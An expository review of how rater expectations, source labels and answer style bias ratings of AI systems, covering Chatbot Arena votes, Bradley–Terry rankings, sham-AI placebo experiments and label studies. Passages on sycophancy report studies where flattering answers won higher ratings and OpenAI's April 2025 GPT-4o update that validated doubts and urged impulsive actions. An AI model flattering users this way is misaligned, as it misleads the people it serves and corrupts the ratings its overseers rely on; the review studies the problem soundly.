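# Telling rater expectations and interaction style apart from system behaviour in ratings of AI helpfulness and safety

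## What can move a rating of an AI system

A rating of an AI system is a score, or a choice between two answers, that expresses how helpful or safe a rater judges the system to be. The rater may be a person or a language model, the kind of program that writes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Public leaderboards rank models by their ratings, and buyers read the leaderboards. Developers use ratings to train models and to help them decide whether to release them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses at ChatGPT. In one update, the company used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training, and before launch it tried the new model on a small group of users to see whether they liked it.

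A difference in ratings may reflect the system, as all of these uses assume, but it may also reflect the rater, who might have seen a famous name above the answer, like long answers with headings, or have become harder to please since last year.

### How people collect ratings

The simplest format is a scale. After a conversation, the rater marks a number, say from 1 to 7, and has to decide alone what a 5 means. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) avoided scores in *Chatbot Arena*, a public website for comparing language models, because they thought it too hard to hold a large crowd of volunteers to one grading standard. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. By 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*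 (2025). Some researchers ask raters for a choice and its strength at once. In *HAL* (2026), a project on making chatbots more human-like, raters picked one of five steps from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B".

Voters can become more likely to reject both of two answers over time without changing how often they prefer the stronger model. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. They explain this by a rise in the quality that voters demand, which affects whether they reject both answers but not which one they think is better.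 Voters may also have started to read more closely and notice more flaws, which the votes cannot distinguish from a higher standard. Harder prompts would produce the same pattern, and they cannot be fully ruled out because the public log contains no prompt text. However, the rise remained after controlling for language and difficulty, and it also appeared among repeat voters, whom the log tracks by network address. Scores on a scale also depend on a private standard, so they would probably drift in the same way.

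A rating can also depend on whether the rater took part in the conversation or only read it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers chatted with a language model for about ten exchanges and rated how much they liked the conversation on a five-point scale. Three outsiders then read the transcript and rated it as if they had been the user. The two sets of liking scores correlated at only 0.14 across 50 conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 across 46 about factual topics (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation). Some of the gap is noise, because the outsiders hardly agreed among themselves, and the small samples make the correlations imprecise. Still, it would be a mistake to treat an outsider's rating as a substitute for the user's.

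Outsiders also tend to let one overall impression affect their scores on every item. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found this halo effect in ratings of transcripts from recommendation chatbots. Scores for many supposedly separate qualities rose and fell together as a single signal. Scores for humanness and rapport were also much less reliable than scores for accuracy or usefulness. A ten-item form may therefore measure far fewer than ten separate qualities.

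Many users never fill in the satisfaction survey. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used GPT-4.1, a language model, to estimate satisfaction from transcripts of a consumer-goods firm's support conversations. The estimates were 2.91 for customers who skipped the survey and 3.62 for those who answered it. Both figures depend on the model's reading of the text, but they suggest that averaging only completed surveys may overstate satisfaction.

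Language models have become common third-party raters because they are fast and cheap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use them: comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, or grading an answer against a reference solution. It reported that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement was lower in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), in which people and two language models judged which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more. People agreed with the models in 59.0% of ratings and with each other in 47.4%. Much of the disagreement came from ties, which people declared in 22% of ratings and the models seldom declared. Without ties, the figures are 76.3% and 65.1%. When people agree with each other this little, agreement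 with them is not a demanding test of a model rater.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same responses by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response was safe, was helpful or carried warnings. The safety verdicts were fairly close on violence and crime but differed more on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses in that second group unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice. Some judges also changed their verdicts when the researchers translated or reworded a response without changing its meaning. A safety rating therefore partly reflects the judge's own standard for safety.

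### From choices to a ranking

A pile of votes between pairs of models is not yet a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $m$ a single number $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that it wins a vote against model $m'$ at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}.$$

Two models with equal numbers each win half the time, and the further $m$'s number is above the other model's, the closer $m$'s chance of winning is to 1. Only the difference between the numbers matters, so adding the same amount to every model's number doesn't change any model's chance of winning. Fitting this statistical model means finding the numbers that make the observed votes most probable.

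Leaderboards usually rescale the result to make it easier to read. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analyses the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, sets the average model at 1000 and makes a 400-point gap equal to tenfold odds, or ten wins for every loss. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

The formula does not tie $\xi$ to quality. Anything that wins votes raises $\xi$, whether it is a correct proof or a habit of putting key phrases in bold, unless the analyst adds terms for style (called style control). A high $\xi$ also doesn't mean that the answers were acceptable. When Chen and colleagues computed such ratings, they counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie between two excellent answers.

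### The causal diagram

It helps to draw the influences on a rating as arrows from cause to effect. Three chains are enough for most purposes:

- system → behaviour → what the rater perceives → rating
- source label → expectation → what the rater perceives → rating
- source label → expectation → what the user asks → behaviour → what the rater perceives → rating

*Behaviour* is everything the system outputs and does, and it consists of content and style. *Content* is what an answer says or does, including its facts, advice, reasoning, omissions, refusals and actions. *Style* is how the answer presents this, including its length, formatting, tone, warmth and confidence of wording. The two can overlap, as in a vaguely worded warning, but it is sometimes possible to change style and leave content nearly unchanged. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4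 reword the list items without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%.

An *expectation* is what a rater believes about a system before seeing the behaviour to be rated. Expectations can come from many sources, but the one highlighted in the diagram is the *source label*, which is whatever the rater learns about where the answer came from, such as a model name, "AI" or "human doctor". The label can affect a rating in two ways. A rater who expects a strong system may read an ambiguous sentence charitably. A user who expects a strong system may also ask it something harder, or explain the problem more fully, and so get a different answer. The second effect occurs only with users, because third-party raters receive a finished transcript that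 their expectations can't change.

Ordinary use adds an arrow from the system to the label, because a product normally appears under its own name. A user who switches to a new model therefore also encounters that model's reputation.

A *mediator* is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect and carries some of the influence. Style is a mediator between system and rating when a new system writes more warmly and the warmth raises its score. Expectation is also a mediator when each system is shown under its own name. A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Suppose a company compares last year's ratings of its old model with this year's ratings of its new one. The date determines which model people rated. If raters became pickier over time, as they did on Chatbot Arena, the date also affects how strictly they rated. The date is then a confounder, and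 it would make the new model look worse than it is.

The same variable can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on the question. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which aims to correct an automatic leaderboard for its preference for long answers, calls length a "confounder" in one place and a "mediator" in others. Length is a mediator if the question is how switching from one system to another changes the rating, since the system determines the length of its answers. If the question is how better content affects the rating, length behaves more like a confounder, because systems with better content may also happen to write more, and the extra length itself raises ratings.

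Randomisation deals with confounders. When a coin flip decides which system a rater gets, the rater's temperament, the date and the topic on their mind cannot influence the assignment. With enough raters, the groups then resemble each other in everything except the system and whatever comes with it. In Compar:IA, by contrast, users choose whether to continue a conversation. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was less strongly associated with winning votes in conversations of several turns than in single exchanges. Formatting may matter less to people once they have talked for a while, but those who carry on may also have cared less about it from the start, so the researchers treat the difference as descriptive only.

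Randomising which system a rater sees does not remove effects that pass through mediators, such as the system's style or displayed name. *HAL* drew its pairs of models at random and gave both chatbots the same persona and interface, so it could attribute the differences in ratings to the models' behaviour. That is fair as long as "behaviour" includes both content and style. If the screen shows a name, randomisation assigns the name along with the system. Separating the name's effect from the system's takes a further step, such as hiding the name (blinding) or randomising names independently.

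### Three questions and one number

People use the same rating to judge whether raters liked the system, whether it behaved well, and whether it would work well in practice. Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" on their slide for the ICML machine-learning conference, which comes close to assuming that a system raters like also behaves well and would work well in practice.

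Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, is the plainest example of how interaction style can make ratings misleading. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. They were honestly reporting what they liked, but their ratings would be poor evidence that the flattering model gave better advice.

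OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored well on the company's test sets, and trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users and launched. Within days it began to withdraw the update because the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". The company also suspected that thumbs-up data used in training had made the model more agreeable. If so, user ratings helped cause the fault, and the same kind of rating failed to reveal it before launch.

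How well a system does in use is another separate matter, because use involves a person with a task. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people work with four language models on five kinds of task, including crosswords, summaries and question answering. Models that did better when tested on their output alone did not always serve people better, and the weakest model on that measure sometimes matched or beat the others when people worked with it. The study shows that even an accurate judgement of an answer can fail to predict what a person will get done with the system that wrote it, though the particular rankings no longer matter because the models are obsolete.

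### An invented example: 5.0 and 5.6

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of an assistant. Each user talks to the assistant about a problem of their own, then rates its helpfulness from 1 to 7. The old version averages 5.0 and the new one 5.6. Every user gives a rating, and there are enough users that chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The screen shows the version's name at the top throughout the conversation.

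Random assignment removes the confounders, since enthusiasts could not choose the new version and both groups rated in the same weeks. The switch from old to new therefore raised the average by 0.6, but this result doesn't show what the increase consists of.

The rise from 5.0 to 5.6 could come from content, if the new version makes fewer mistakes and gives more useful advice. It could also come from style, if the new version gives the same advice in a warmer tone and under tidy headings. Some of it could come from the name, either because users who saw that they had the new version judged the same sentences more kindly, or because they put more effort into their questions and got better answers. These effects can partly cancel out, for example if slightly worse advice lowered the rating by 0.2 while tone and name together raised it by 0.8. The company would see the same two ratings in all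 of these cases.

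## What raters expect, tested with AI systems that do nothing

In the invented example, users' beliefs about the new version could explain some of the rise from 5.0 to 5.6. To test how much belief alone can change a rating, researchers have borrowed a method from drug trials, in which some patients get a pill with no active ingredient. The researchers tell people that an AI is helping them with a task, give them no help, and compare their ratings and results with those from the same task without the supposed AI.

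### Expectation, and what it is not

An *expectation* is the belief a rater holds beforehand. Experiments usually measure it by asking participants, just before the task, to predict on a seven-point scale how well they will do with the system compared with the alternatives.

A *placebo response* is a change in a person's experience or performance that their belief causes once they use the system. Someone who predicts, before using an AI-assisted mouse, that it will speed them up has an expectation. If they then click faster, or find the clicking less tiring, because of that belief, they also have a placebo response. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) uses the terms this way. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) uses "placebo effect" more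 loosely, applying it even when people only still believe, after use, that the system improved their performance.

*Demand characteristics* are cues that lead participants to guess which answer the experimenter wants. Someone who has just read about a neural network that senses stress may predict a better score because they think the experimenter wants that answer, even though their belief hasn't changed.

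A *justified prior belief* is an expectation with good grounds. For example, a person who has used an assistant for a year and found it right nine times out of ten has reason to expect a good answer. If they can't check the next answer, that record is a sensible basis for rating the system, but a less helpful one for rating that particular answer. Sham experiments avoid this problem by giving raters a false belief, which may affect their ratings but carries no information about the system.

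### Why use a system that does nothing

When people rate a working assistant, their expectations and its behaviour can both affect the ratings. A sham system gives no AI help, although people believe it does, so there is no helpful behaviour to rate. Suppose researchers randomly assign who gets which description, or the order in which each person gets them. If people then rate a task done "with AI" more highly than the same task done without it, the difference must come from the description or the props used with it.

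Kosch and colleagues distinguish two uses of a sham system. A placebo study compares it with no system, to measure the effect of belief. A placebo-controlled study compares it with a working system, to see whether the working system adds anything beyond belief. They searched a large archive of computing papers and found only four placebo-controlled studies of how people use computers. In *Evaluating Interactive AI*, Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) set up a workshop to teach researchers to use such controls.

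A chatbot is a poor choice for a sham AI because users would notice at once that it wrote nothing. The experiments therefore use a supposed AI that works in the background, for example by choosing the next puzzle or steadying a cursor. They cleanly test the effect of belief but provide only indirect evidence about how people rate written answers.

In both experiments by Kosch and colleagues, people rearranged scrambled letters into English words. For the first, the researchers recruited 369 people but analysed data from only 255, mainly because many of the others failed a quiz on the instructions. Participants had 45 seconds for each word. The researchers told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty, another that it would depend on their errors, and a third that a neural network would read heart rate and emotion from the webcam and choose puzzles to suit. In fact, everyone got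 the same 20 puzzles in random order. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75, each of whom solved 40 puzzles with the webcam "AI" and 40 without it.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), a letter flashed up for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to say which of two letters it was. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress. All 64 people in the analysis did the task both with the AI "active" and with it "inactive". The researchers told 31 of them that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and told the other 33 that it had done the opposite.

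Some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" merely have a button that opens a chatbot. Von Felten and colleagues wanted to know how such a claim affects people who use the mouse. They had 28 students click on targets of different sizes and distances, 675 clicks each, always with the same ordinary office mouse. In one block, the researchers made no claim of AI assistance. In another, they said "predictive AI" would correct jerky movements, and in a third, they said AI would adjust the cursor using signals from a sensor under the student's left hand. They also staged a small setup error to make the story convincing.

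### Before use, people expect AI to help

The claims about the mouse had a large effect on what students expected. On the seven-point scale, their expectations were 3.61 with the plain mouse, 5.57 with predictive AI and 5.64 with the biosensor. The more elaborate biosensor story raised expectations little more than the predictive AI story did. In the second puzzle experiment, people predicted that they would solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it.

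The results of the first puzzle experiment were less clear. The group who thought the difficulty would follow their errors expected to do better than the group with no assistance. The webcam story had no statistically significant effect on forecasts (p = 0.086), and a further analysis was inconclusive. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people may need a rough idea of how a system works before they form a firm expectation of it. The webcam story raised forecasts when the same people did the task under both conditions, perhaps because they had a trial run and could compare the two directly.

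Kloft and colleagues found that people were optimistic even about an AI that had been described negatively. Participants' forecasts before the task and estimates after it averaged 142 of 200 letters right with the AI active and 130 with it inactive. The negative description had no clearly distinguishable effect on this belief, though that doesn't show it had no effect. On the seven-point question about overall performance, the negative group was an estimated half a point or so below the positive one, with a 95% interval from a full point lower to almost level.

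An online follow-up with 90 people suggests that some participants had not taken in the warning. Everyone read the negative description, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before going on. Those who did expected less from the AI. Their average forecast of overall performance was 4.59, against 5.11 in the other group, where 4 meant no difference. They expected about 3 more correct answers with the AI than without it, compared with about 20 more in the other group, and their figure was indistinguishable from zero. They still thought the AI would make them faster and better overall. A negative description can therefore lower expectations if people absorb it, but this one did not make their expectations negative.

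These participants were probably relying on their existing beliefs about AI in general. The paper's title gives one participant's reasoning, that AI improves our performance and so this one will too. Such a belief may rest on real experience with other products, but it was not evidence about this system, whose reported record was bad. Raters may therefore have expectations even when a system is described neutrally, and researchers who want to know what those expectations are have to ask.

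### After use, the answer depends on the question

In the second puzzle experiment, people rated their performance lower after the task than before it, with the average across both conditions falling from 4.29 to 2.95. Their ratings from before and after the task averaged 4.31 with the supposed AI and 2.93 without it. Ratings fell by about the same amount in both conditions, and the analysis found no sign that the gap had narrowed.

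Participants also reported adaptation that had not happened. In the first puzzle experiment, people who thought the difficulty followed their errors rated how well the puzzles had adapted to their performance at 23.5 on a scale from 5 to 35, while the group with no assistance rated it at 17.4. People given the webcam story were the most convinced that the puzzles had adapted to their stress. Kosch and colleagues propose confirmation bias as one explanation. An easy puzzle straight after a mistake looks like adaptation, and people may remember it better than the mistakes that no easy puzzle followed.

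Less of the optimism remained after the letter task. On a slider from 0 (slower with the AI) to 100 (faster), the average rating fell from 62.5 before use to 54.6 after, close to the neutral 50. When Kloft and colleagues asked whether the AI had improved performance, both groups answered near the middle of the scale.

None of the three studies found a reliable difference in workload between working with the sham and without it. Each measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding, hurried and frustrating a task felt. In the mouse study, the averages on a scale from 0 to 100 were 39.2 for the plain mouse, 37.6 for predictive AI and 35.7 for the biosensor. In the second puzzle experiment, workload was, if anything, higher with the sham.

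The usability scores in the mouse study are harder to interpret. The plain mouse scored 83.2 out of 100, predictive AI 82.7 and the biosensor 73.3. One standard test found a difference between the three (p = 0.02), but a second test, better suited to the uneven distribution of the scores, did not (p = 0.10). If students did find the biosensor version less usable, belief may not be the reason. They had to keep their left hand on a sensor, and one complained of having to concentrate on that hand. Because they were partly rating a real inconvenience, this condition isolates the effect of belief less well than the predictive AI condition does.

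Students' answers in the same study's interviews were more like a placebo response. Most said they had noticed some AI support, and they described the predictive mouse as smoother and faster, though some wondered whether they had just had more practice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret the interviews as a sign that expectations can affect people's broader experience without changing their questionnaire scores. But students who had just heard three technical descriptions had every reason to mention the benefits described in them, so demand characteristics are harder to exclude here than in the rest of the study.

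No student suspected deception, even when the researchers asked directly, but someone who believes the cover story can still try to please. Two other results are better evidence that politeness isn't the full explanation. People in the letter task expected to do better with an AI whose description said they would do worse. The students with the mouse gave much higher forecasts for AI but no clearly better usability scores, although a wish to please should have raised both. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, people had passed a quiz on the descriptions and then compared their own condition with the others, so a wish to please may account for some of the gap.

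### What a null result from 28 people can exclude

Von Felten and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect ($f = 0.25$), where $f$ is the standard deviation of the condition averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Workload scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so an effect of this size would mean a gap of about 7 points between the plain mouse and both "AI" versions. The study would miss an effect that large one time in five, and smaller ones more often, so a non-significant result does not show that the conditions were equal. To test for equality, the researchers could have chosen the smallest difference that would matter and used an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude it.

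The published averages and test statistics allow a rough estimate of what the data do exclude. For predictive AI compared with the plain mouse, the 95% intervals are approximately:

- throughput: from 0.11 bits per second lower to 0.17 higher
- workload: from 7 points lower to 4 points higher
- usability: from 8 points lower to 7 points higher

Throughput measures speed and accuracy together. It divides the difficulty of a movement, $\log_2(2D/W)$ for a target of width $W$ at distance $D$, by the time the movement takes. The researchers replaced $W$ with a width calculated from where the clicks actually landed, so fast but sloppy clicking does not raise the score. The average with the plain mouse was 5.54 bits per second, so the data are evidence against a gain of more than about 3%. The evidence on opinions is much weaker. If belief in the AI made the task feel 5 points easier, or the mouse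 seem 5 points more usable, this study could easily have missed it.

The study also has a gap, because students predicted how well they would do relative to the other conditions but did not answer the same question afterwards. Kosch and colleagues found a lasting difference on that kind of question. The two papers agree about workload but tested different things about perceived improvement, so the mouse study is not a failed replication.

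### Performance hardly moves

In the second puzzle experiment, people expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without, a difference of less than a fifth of one puzzle. The data were 7.7 times more likely if the sham AI had no effect than under the alternative the researchers specified. The groups in the first experiment did not differ reliably either.

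Kosch and colleagues nevertheless see partial support for an effect on performance, because expectations and results were correlated. In the second experiment, people who expected a larger advantage from the AI also did relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). However, the researchers randomised the order of the conditions, not how much people expected from the AI. People who had the AI second had already practised on 40 puzzles, and may therefore have both expected more and solved more. Von Felten and colleagues looked for a similar correlation with the mouse and found none.

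Only Kloft and colleagues report better performance with a sham AI. With the AI "active", responses took 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and 90.1% were correct instead of 89.4%. The researchers fitted a model that treats each choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. According to this model, people gathered evidence faster with the sham and waited for slightly more of it before they answered.

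There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, if belief caused the improvement, people who believed in the AI should have improved more, but the effect did not depend on belief. After the researchers revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed in the system and 27 said they had partly doubted it. These answers may be unreliable, since it is easy to claim doubts after learning the truth. Second, the estimate for speed draws on about 22,500 responses from 58 people, but the average change was only 0.12 times the standard deviation of the change across people. A simple test with one value per person would not distinguish that from zero. The researchers' model of the decision process implies a larger standardised effect (0.74), so the finding is worth replicating, but it is still weak evidence.

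Participants thought the AI meant about 13 more correct letters in 200, but the measured improvement was only between one and two letters, and even that may not be real.

### When the system works: assimilation and contrast

Most people who rate AI are rating a system that does something, and then an expectation can pull the rating in either direction. In *assimilation*, the rating moves towards the expectation. In *contrast*, it moves away, because the rater reacts to the gap between what they expected and what they got. A system that beats low expectations then gets a higher rating than the same system after a grand introduction. A simple formula covers both. If $e$ is the expected quality, $x$ the quality the rater would perceive without any expectation, and $r$ the rating, then

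$$r = x + k\,(e - x).$$

A positive $k$ gives assimilation, a negative $k$ gives contrast, and with $k = 0$ the expectation makes no difference.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a pattern that looks like assimilation. They offered 365 British workers a choice between two chatbots, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. About half the participants also saw energy labels, which gave the five-star chatbot an F and the three-star chatbot a B. The labels raised the share who picked the three-star chatbot from 4.7% to 39.3%. Among those who saw the labels, people who chose the supposedly weaker model were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33).

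Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect of expecting less. But participants chose their own model, and the 68 people who took the greener one may have differed from the other 105, for instance by caring more about the environment and thinking less of AI. People who picked the five-star model may also have wanted to feel that they had chosen well. Comparing only people who saw the labels does not solve this, because they still chose their own model. It would be safer to compare everyone who saw the labels with everyone who did not, because the labels were shown at random. That comparison would dilute the effect, because most people in both groups chose the five-star model, and the labels themselves might also affect satisfaction. The result is suggestive, and the setting is closer to everyday use than a sham mouse, but the study does not establish that the belief caused the lower ratings.

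*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger experimental support for contrast. Participants planned a trip by text with a trained human operator they thought was an AI. The researchers introduced the "AI" as modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, or gave no comparison. The operator did not know which introduction each participant had received. A separate group of people had judged the four characters, which combine high or low competence with high or low warmth.

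Before the chat, people expected the low-competence characters to be less usable than the high-competence ones (2.41 against 3.10 on a five-point scale). Afterwards, they rated the low-competence characters as more usable (4.02 against 3.58). They were also more willing to keep using the low-competence characters (4.25 against 3.42) and to cooperate with them (4.39 against 3.69). Both groups of characters exceeded expectations on usability, but the high-competence ones did so by less.

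The low-competence characters had an advantage only after people used them, as contrast predicts. In a separate study, 80 people who only read the descriptions were less willing to cooperate with the low-competence characters and much less interested in trying them (1.50 against 2.95). This suggests that the advantage doesn't come from people simply being more patient with a toddler. It may also appear only when a system does much better than people expected. When Khadpe and colleagues tested five levels of competence, people were most willing to keep using the "toddler", and the other four did not differ reliably from each other.

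By contrast, people were more willing to cooperate with a character introduced as warm (4.23 against 3.85) and wrote more to it, but they did not rate it as significantly warmer afterwards. Khadpe and colleagues count this as partial support for assimilation. The same introduction can therefore lower one rating by describing the character as competent and raise another by describing it as warm.

### Why the results differ between tasks

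A positive description of AI usually raises people's expectations. It can also affect how much they later think the AI helped, but less consistently, and the effect can reverse with a working system. These studies found no reliable effect on workload and little or none on performance.

Part of the explanation is probably that people who solve 24 puzzles with an AI can't see how many they would have solved without it. They need that comparison to judge whether the AI improved their performance, and they can fall back on what they believe about the AI to make it. They know more directly how tiring the task felt, and the number of words they solved doesn't depend on their opinion.

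The direction of the effect may depend on how large and obvious the surprise is. Three stars instead of five is a modest difference, and the quality of a chatbot's answer is often hard to judge, so people can rely on the stars instead. It is hard to overlook the surprise when a system described as a "toddler" books flights competently. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment on video games by Michalco and colleagues that fits this account. Favourable reviews raised players' ratings of a game that lived up to them but lowered ratings of an unenjoyable one. This remains a hypothesis, because the chatbot and travel studies differ in many other ways, including whether people chose the system themselves.

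Subtracting a sham's rating from a working system's rating does not always isolate the effect of the system's behaviour. It does so only if raters' beliefs about the system add the same amount to both ratings. If the working system exceeds or falls short of expectations in a way that the sham cannot, those beliefs affect the two ratings differently.

Helpfulness ratings are especially susceptible to raters' expectations. To judge how much an assistant helped, users have to compare the result with what they would have managed alone, which they rarely get to see.

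## The same answer under different names

Sham systems isolate the effect of belief by giving raters no AI help to judge. But raters usually judge a real answer, often with a name above it. Researchers can keep that answer word for word and change only the name. The *label effect* is the resulting difference in the average rating.

### Why the text has to stay the same

Let $R(t, l)$ be the average rating of text $t$ under source label $l$. For an answer $t_A$ that an AI wrote, the effect of the label "human" rather than "AI" is $R(t_A, \text{human}) - R(t_A, \text{AI})$. Many studies instead compare a human answer $t_H$ under the label "human" with an AI answer under the label "AI". That gap is a sum of two parts:

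$$\begin{aligned} R(t_H, \text{human}) - R(t_A, \text{AI}) = {} & [R(t_A, \text{human}) - R(t_A, \text{AI})] \\ & + [R(t_H, \text{human}) - R(t_A, \text{human})]. \end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the label effect and the second is the difference between the texts.

The effects of who wrote a reply and how it is labelled can cancel out. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (PNAS, 2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had people describe a complex situation they were dealing with and then read a reply from a person or an AI, with the label varied as well. According to the summary in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people felt more heard by replies the AI wrote and by replies labelled "human". *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova,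 Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate, so a study with only accurate labels would have missed both effects.

The gap also depends on who the human writers are. In their own experiments, Wenger and colleagues had people imagine a situation such as a father's sudden death, choose between a deck of replies marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and rate the reply they drew. The labels were always accurate. In one experiment with American undergraduates, student research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI's replies scored about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making people feel heard. In another, crisis responders and people selected for their empathetic replies wrote the human replies, and the AI's lead was only about 0.2 points. The labels were the same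 in both experiments, but the situations differed, so better writers may not explain the whole change.

People nevertheless chose the human deck 57% to 62% of the time across four experiments, the last of which used situations from their own lives. They chose a deck knowing only its label and rated a reply after reading it, so the choices and ratings need not conflict, though Wenger and colleagues call the combination a paradox. The ratings also don't compare randomised groups, because people rated only replies from the source they had picked for that situation.

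### Identical medical advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, measured the label effect directly. They prepared four short exchanges in which a patient asks about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or reflux disease and gets one answer. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted every answer, and a physician edited it. The researchers told 350 people that a doctor had written the answers, another 350 that an AI had, and a third 350 that the two had worked together. Each person saw only one label, so nobody could compare labels.

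People who saw the "human" label rated the answers as more empathetic ($d = 0.27$) and more reliable ($d = 0.28$) than people who saw the "AI" label. Here $d$ is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the "human" group would give a higher score than a random member of the "AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Answers labelled as coming from a doctor and an AI together scored no better than answers labelled as coming from an AI alone.

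The label had no detectable effect on how easy people found the answers to understand. A second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, found the same pattern. Its results make an effect on comprehensibility larger than about $d = 0.2$ unlikely. The effects on the other two ratings were not much larger than that, so it is safer to conclude only that the label mattered less for comprehensibility than for those ratings, since a small effect remains possible.

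In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved ($d$ of at least 0.31). The researchers excluded 137 people who misremembered the label, so the effect on everyone who sees such a label is probably somewhat smaller. At the end, 19.3% of the "human" group and 18.5% of the "AI" group saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. This similarity doesn't necessarily contradict their stated reluctance, because people may save a link out of curiosity. The data are also compatible with a real difference of about five percentage points.

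### Fifty minutes with the same chatbot

Reis and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in someone else's place, whereas the 110 people in Hong Kong who took part in *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (Keung and So, 2025) chatted for 50 minutes about a problem of their own. The researchers told each person, at random, that the counsellor was a human or an AI. In fact, everyone talked to the same GPT-4 chatbot, which replied at the speed of a human typist. On ten-point scales, the group that expected a human rated support quality 7.12 on average, and the group that expected an AI rated it 6.34. The difference is about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.34 points.

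Both groups used the same chatbot, but their conversations differed. People may confide differently when they think they are talking to a human counsellor, and get different replies as a result. The gap of 0.78 points therefore includes any effect of the label on the chat itself. A second comparison avoids this problem by using two ratings of the same chat. When Keung and So told the first group that its counsellor was a chatbot, the group's average rating fell from 7.12 to 6.61. This drop of 0.51 points is closer to a pure label effect, although some of it may reflect annoyance at the deception.

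Keung and So attribute the lower ratings to a "perceptual fear" of AI, but participants' scores on an AI anxiety questionnaire were not reliably related to their ratings. Reported stress fell by similar amounts in the two groups (0.67 and 0.54 points), so there is no clear sign that the label changed how much the chat relieved stress. Of the 161 recruits, 47 dropped out or chatted for less than 40 minutes. If the label affected who stayed, the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

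In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave all participants AI-written replies with randomly assigned labels. According to Wenger and colleagues, participants found replies labelled "human" more empathetic, but less so if they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them.

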